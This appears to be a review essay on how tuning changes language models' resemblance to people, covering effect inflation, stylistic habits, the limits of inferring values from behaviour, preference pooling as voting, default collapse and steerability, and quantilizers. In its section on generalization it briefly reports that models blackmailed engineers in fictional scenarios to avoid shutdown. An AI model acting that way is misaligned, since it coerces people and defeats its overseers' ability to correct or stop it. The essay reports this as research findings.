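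Cui and colleagues used models to simulate 156 randomly selected studies. The simulations reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, depending on the model. But up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulations. A model that reports an effect almost every time will reproduce most real effects, so the 81 percent figure is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

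Too little variety can cause this problem even if a model predicts every average correctly. Suppose a message raises the average donation from $50 to $52, and people's donations have a standard deviation of $20. With 300 people in each group, the difference is 1.2 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for significance. If simulated donations have the same averages but a standard deviation of $12, the difference is 2.0 times its standard error and counts as significant. Its standardized size (the difference divided by the standard deviation) also grows from 0.10 to 0.17.

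A ratio of 0.6 between the standard deviations is within the range Huang and colleagues found for general-purpose models. When the outcome is a choice, sharpening can also widen the gap between the averages, as it does between groups. These mechanisms can inflate effects even if nobody prefers large ones. But it is unclear how much of the inflation they explain without a comparison of base and tuned models on the same experiments.

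Hullman and colleagues recommend correcting simulations with real data. A researcher runs the experiment on some people, measures the error in the model's predictions for them, and uses it to adjust a larger set of predictions. Under certain assumptions, this removes the model's bias, but the gain over using people alone may be small.

### Overused words and grammar

Tuned models also have recognizable writing habits. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a study in which Reinhart and colleagues gave models 500 words of human text, had them write the next 500, and compared the results with human writing on 66 features of grammar and style. Tuned models used present participial clauses, as in "The talks ended early, raising fears of a strike", two to five times as often as people. They used nouns made from other words, such as "implementation", 1.5 to 2 times as often.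 GPT-4o and its smaller version used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did.

Llama base models wrote more like people than their tuned versions did. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a Llama 3.1 base model matched human style best overall. Pre-training text alone therefore doesn't seem to produce these habits.

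Sharpening can produce some of them. In the same benchmark, GPT-3.5 did very well in text-completion mode at temperature 1 and very badly at temperature 0, although only the sampling had changed. But if a word has a 5 percent chance of coming next, always choosing it would make it only 20 times as common at that point. A hundredfold increase probably requires something more, such as tuning that rewards a particular tone or makes the model write more scenes where "palpable" fits. Typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text, also doesn't easily explain why models favour words that people rarely use.

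A model can have these habits and still resemble an average writer in other ways. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites a comparison of news texts in which human writers differed more from one another than from any of the models. We would expect this result if the models were close to the average writer. If many independent habits vary equally among writers, two writers are typically about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the average.

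Tuning doesn't amplify every habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested em dashes, which many readers associate with chatbots, by having the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write ten essays. The base version used four in about 8,000 words, and the tuned version used none. Four dashes are too few to conclude much about Llama, but the result fits the paper's view that tuning can strengthen or suppress the same habit, depending on the developer.

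## What does each outcome imply for learning human values?

Value learning means building a system that infers what people value from their behaviour, judgements or text. A faithful copy, including people's mistakes, is ideal for predicting them. But an assistant that acts on people's behalf should follow their values without repeating their mistakes, and it can't tell from a record of behaviour alone which parts reflect values and which are mistakes.

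Suppose someone takes a guaranteed $5 over a 60 percent chance of $10, although the gamble pays $6 on average. They may dislike risk, or they may want as much money as possible and have misjudged the gamble. An assistant that later invests their savings should choose safe investments in the first case and accept some risk in the second.

### Why behaviour can't separate mistakes from preferences

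Inverse reinforcement learning infers from a person's behaviour the rewards they seem to be pursuing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as two parts. The reward function R scores each action in each situation, and the planner p, which includes all the person's biases and limitations, turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R), which is what the person does in each situation.

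For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. So even someone who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation couldn't rule out a single reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann give three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly:

| Reward | Planner | What this implies about the person |
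|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and does what the person does | They want nothing |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest immediate reward | They never make mistakes |
| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest immediate reward | They always do the worst thing they can |

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of ambiguity, doesn't rule out the three absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. Any such program can also produce the policy with a short extra instruction, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The absurd explanations add only a few instructions to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing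 the sign of a sensible reward and having the planner minimize it also barely lengthens the program. The behaviour stays the same, but the explanation now implies that the person wants the opposite of what they seemed to want.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which habits are biases. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more simply that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does. The missing information has to come from what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as the assumption that letting an irrelevant number affect a price estimate is a mistake. They see this as an instance of David Hume's point that you can't derive what ought to be from what is.

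This second step is less secure than the first. If people really do act by planning towards goals, a sensible explanation of their behaviour may be complex and still be part of the shortest program that reproduces it. The argument might also prove too much. A "law" under which an empty universe turns into exactly what we observe fits all the evidence, yet physicists still make progress by preferring simple laws. The reply works only if people have something like a reward function in their heads. If their behaviour comes from a mix of habits and drives, the shortest program may not have a part that corresponds to their values.

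A model that only imitates people never has to resolve this ambiguity. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes between attributing preferences to people to predict their behavior and attributing preferences to them to satisfy those preferences. The ambiguity matters only for the second purpose, when a system is supposed to do better for people than they do for themselves.

Language models may make the missing assumptions easier to supply. *Preferences and biases* suggests that an AI that understands human concepts might need only a brief indication of which ones matter. People often agree about who is being irrational, and their writing is full of regrets, advice and criticism. But those judgements are biased too. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o inferred preferences from choices almost exactly as people do, treating others' choices as close to perfectly rational. An assistant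 that learned this habit would mistake too many errors for preferences.

RLHF has a built-in normative assumption, because the Bradley–Terry model treats choices that go against a rater's preferences as random noise. So if raters usually choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the reward model treats the wrong answer as what they want.

### Can a vote correct moral mistakes?

Some chess models outperformed the players they learned from because the players' mistakes were scattered and there were objectively better moves to find. It is doubtful whether either condition holds for moral questions.

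Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, combining many people's judgements could in principle find the truth. But people in a society learn their moral views from similar families, religions and laws, so their errors are probably correlated, and a majority vote can't remove errors that most voters share. A sharpened model of a society that accepted slavery would have given pro-slavery answers more consistently than its members did, while a faithful copy would at least have given abolitionist answers as often as they did.

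A moral realist could instead try to copy the people with the best moral judgement. Chess players have ratings, but we have no agreed test of moral expertise. If a model did surpass us morally, we might notice only that it disagreed with us.

Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of people's attitudes. Suppose 60 percent of people put honesty above loyalty and 40 percent put loyalty first. On many anti-realist views, the 40 percent need not have made any mistake, so a model that always puts honesty first leaves out some people's values rather than correcting an error.

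Anti-realism still leaves room for mistakes. A judgement can rest on a false belief about the facts, contradict the person's other commitments, or change with the wording of the question. Combining several judgements from the same person therefore makes sense. If someone reports their settled view correctly 80 percent of the time, the majority of five independent reports is correct 94 percent of the time. Realists and anti-realists can both accept this sharpening, because it brings a person's answers closer to what that person thinks. Sharpening across people is harder to defend, because it assumes that their disagreements are mistakes.

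### Pooling raters is a form of voting

Preference tuning usually combines ratings from many people into one reward model. When there are two possible answers, this can turn a 60/40 split among raters into a 98/2 split in the model's outputs. When there are more than two, the model's most common answer may not be the one most raters prefer.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies ratings that depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rating but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. It proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such ratings ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

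Suppose 100 people rank three kinds of answer: a short one, one with an explanation, and one with a lecture. Sixty prefer them in that order. The other forty like the explanation best, then the lecture, then the short answer.

| Answer | Preferred to short | Preferred to explanation | Preferred to lecture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explanation | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
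| Lecture | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The explanation wins, although 60 percent of raters like the short answer best. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes gives the explanation a reward 0.31 higher than the short answer's. If the model was equally likely to give each of the three answers before tuning, tuning with a β of 0.1 makes it give the explanation about 95 percent of the time.

This may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks the explanation last. But the explanation wins only because the lecture, which nobody ranks first, is among the options. If raters compared only the other two answers, the short one would win by 60 to 40. A developer can therefore change which answer wins by changing which losing answers the raters see.

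Raters can also manipulate the outcome. If the sixty who want short answers pretend to prefer the lecture to the explanation, the explanation's average falls to 40 percent and the lecture's rises to 50 percent, so the short answer wins with 60 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count gives people this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

Borda count also doesn't account for how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the benefit to each of 80 high-income students by 1 point and raises it for each of 20 low-income students by 20 points. Total benefit rises by 320 points, but 80 percent of raters vote against mentioning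 it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that sees only which of two answers people prefer can always recover the average benefit. However, preference learning usually ranks answers correctly if the hidden differences among raters affect every answer in the same way.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every way of training on preferences implies some voting rule. It also notes that the comparison with elections is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of answers, and the answers that raters see change as the model does.

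Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one score. A wide range suggests hidden disagreement. They tested it on a dataset where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. They then had each reward model choose between a safe and a harmful response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training:

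| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness ratings only | 4% | 50% |
| Both, with one score | 25% | 68% |
| Both, with a range of scores | 32% | 66% |
| The same, judging by the low end of the range | 13% | 66% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its predicted range, not from predicting a range alone. Judging by the low end penalizes answers that some raters would strongly dislike, which is sensible when one group of raters is watching for danger. On contested moral questions, it could make a model avoid any answer that a minority hates, including some that most people need.

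### What happens to the view that loses?

A model that favours one side of a disagreement by default may still present the other side well when asked, in which case the one-sided default does limited damage. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether this ability, called steerability, survives one-sided training.

The researchers used 2,953 multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism and tolerance of uncertainty versus a need for structure. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each dimension, they trained one copy of each model towards each side, making twelve runs per model. They kept about half of the questions out of training, including every question about work or family.

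They measured three things on these new questions. The default is how often the model picks the trained side when the prompt favours neither. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows both an instruction to take one side and an instruction to take the other, so a model that always picks the trained side scores zero. It counts as recognized only if the model can tell which answer matches each side. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning:

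| Stage | Trained side by default | Steerable | Recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After extra training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Dierking and colleagues call the change in the first column default collapse. It happened on all six dimensions in both directions, even when the model had initially leaned the other way. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, steerability fell below 25 percent with a weak KL penalty and stayed above 80 percent with a strong one.

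To test whether the models were unable to give the other side's answer or could but didn't, the researchers compared how well the models could be steered to that answer with how well they could recognize which view an answer fits. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. They then trained the collapsed models only to identify which answer fits which view. After a small number of training steps, the models could be steered again, though most of the trained default remained.

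The quick recovery suggests to me nothing was permanently erased.

Free-text answers also suggest that some of the large loss comes from a habit tied to the format of the training questions. On a scale where 7 is full agreement with the requested side and 4 is neutral, answers for the side that training opposed fell from 6.28 to 5.12. They still favored that side, although the same models almost never picked its option in multiple-choice questions.

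The link between recognition and steerability is also less certain than the table suggests. The prompts for the two tasks are worded alike, so training on one could directly improve the other. A second experiment used survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. One-sided training lowered steerability from 46 to 31 percent, yet recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. Extra training on recognition still raised steerability to 66 percent.

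For RLHF, the researchers also simulated raters who disagree, by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25 or 45 percent of the training questions. The table shows how often the model then picked the majority's side by default:

| Training questions that favour the majority's side | Strong penalty (β = 0.2) | Weak penalty (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

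With a weak penalty, a 75 percent majority had the same effect as unanimity. The reward model had learned to score the majority's side higher on nearly every question, including new ones. With a 55 percent majority, the typical reward gap was 0.01 or less, but under a penalty this weak, RLHF can turn even that gap into a clear default. These figures are less reliable than those for fine-tuning, because the RLHF models often put most of their probability on outputs other than the two answer letters.

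### Do trained values spread to new situations?

The trained default was almost as strong on questions about work and family, which the models had never trained on, and it carried over to free-text answers. Anthropic's experience seems to have been different. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes an example. Models had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down, and training on similar scenarios reduced the blackmail but not misbehaviour in separate audits.

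These results are compatible because "new" means something different in each. Dierking and colleagues changed the topic but kept the same value and the same kind of everyday dilemma. An audit may put a model in a long task where nobody asks about values and misbehaving would help it succeed. A model can learn to favour the group over the individual in advice about family life without applying that value when it runs a company's computer systems.

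Training can also generalize further than Anthropic's remark might suggest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents were searching for methods that did well on several tests at once, which is a better way to find training that generalizes than practising on one scenario. For value learning, the worry is a default that spreads to every conversation about a topic but doesn't hold when the model acts.

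### Staying close to human behaviour

One argument for imitation is safety. People rarely cause disasters, so a faithful copy should rarely cause them either. A system that searches for the highest-scoring action has no such protection. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a program told to make money on the stock market that would do so even if that caused a crash.

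The same announcement introduced quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a compromise. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that people might take and ranks the actions by an imperfect score, such as expected profit. It then picks at random from the best fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1), keeping the actions' relative probabilities.

This limits the harm from a bad score. Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the original distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q and reduces the rest to zero. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so

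expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of the original distribution

Suppose one human action in 10,000 would cause a crash, and the score ranks these actions highest. A program that maximizes the score causes a crash every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 1,000 actions. If the scores follow a bell curve, the quantilizer's average score is still about 1.75 standard deviations above the human average.

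Drawing ten answers from a base model and keeping the best-scoring one can also make a harmful answer at most ten times as likely, because it can be chosen only if it is among the ten. The KL penalty in RLHF sets a much looser limit. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, tuning can make an answer up to 22,000 times as likely.

Quantilizers have serious limits. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one crash is about 10 percent for the people in this example, but up to 63 percent for the quantilizer. A hard problem may need an action that people would find only once in a million attempts. For the quantilizer to pick that action reliably, q has to be about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows a millionfold increase in harm. The guarantee also assumes that the starting distribution is human, and a tuned chatbot that already behaves unlike people would not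 meet that assumption.

A quantilizer does not protect minority views either. It limits how much more likely an answer can become, but it never gives an answer outside the top-scoring fraction q. With q = 0.1, an answer that only a tenth of people would give can become the only answer if it scores highest.

### Setting the mix of views in advance

Dierking and colleagues propose a method aimed at the opposite problem, views that disappear. The developer specifies how often each view should appear on a contested topic, and training penalizes the model for departing from that target. If p(s) is the share of answers that would express view s after ordinary RLHF, and q(s) is now the target share, the best possible model gives view s a share proportional to

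p(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α

Here α runs from 0, where the target has no effect, to 1, where the model matches it exactly. If ordinary tuning would produce a 98/2 split and the target is 50/50, an α of 0.5 gives about 88/12 and an α of 0.9 gives about 60/40. Within each view, the model still favours the answers with the highest rewards, so it can drop badly written arguments for a position and still express that position.

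In the practical version, called stance-distribution matching, one AI judge decides which prompts concern the chosen topic and another rates which side each answer takes on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers rewarded a Llama model for favoring competitive achievement while training it to match a target distribution of views on hierarchy. Its default probability of choosing the achievement side rose from 43 to 97 percent, and its views on hierarchy moved closer to the target, with the KL divergence falling from 0.58 to 0.24. In a second run, which rewarded indulgence and set a target for views on individualism, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

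The method moved the models towards the target without matching it. It compares the target with the pooled answers to all relevant prompts, so a model could meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. The targets didn't come from human data and gave no weight to neutral answers. In the second run, much of the improvement came from cutting neutral answers from 24 to 14 percent. If most people are near the middle, a target like this trains the model to caricature the disagreement. The researchers have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

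### One standard or many?

Variety is a poor goal when a question has a right answer, or when a wrong answer could kill people. If one person in a thousand would help a stranger poison a city's water, a model that copied people faithfully and received a million such requests would help a thousand times. For requests like these, a developer should want the model to refuse every time and to be hard to steer. People can also know a firm standard in advance, criticize it and check whether the model follows it.

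For many other questions, the right answer depends on who is asking. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products by default but should stop when it learns the user is vegan. A single default does little harm here as long as the model can depart from it.

Always defaulting to the majority's view matches more individual users than varying the default at random, just as always giving the most likely answer is right more often than sampling. A model that adapts to each user's preferences, by inferring them or prompting the user to state them, could do far better than either, so losing steerability may matter more than having a one-sided default.

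The case for varying the default answer is stronger when the user hasn't formed a view. A chatbot that gives everyone the same advice about whether to put family before career could push millions of people the same way, while a person who did this would affect only a few. Setting out both positions would avoid this without leaving each user's advice to chance.

Developers still have to decide which questions belong in which category and, for the contested ones, whether the mix should follow opinion polls or give each position equal space. Dierking and colleagues separate this normative problem from the technical one of making a model follow the decision, and their method addresses only the technical one.
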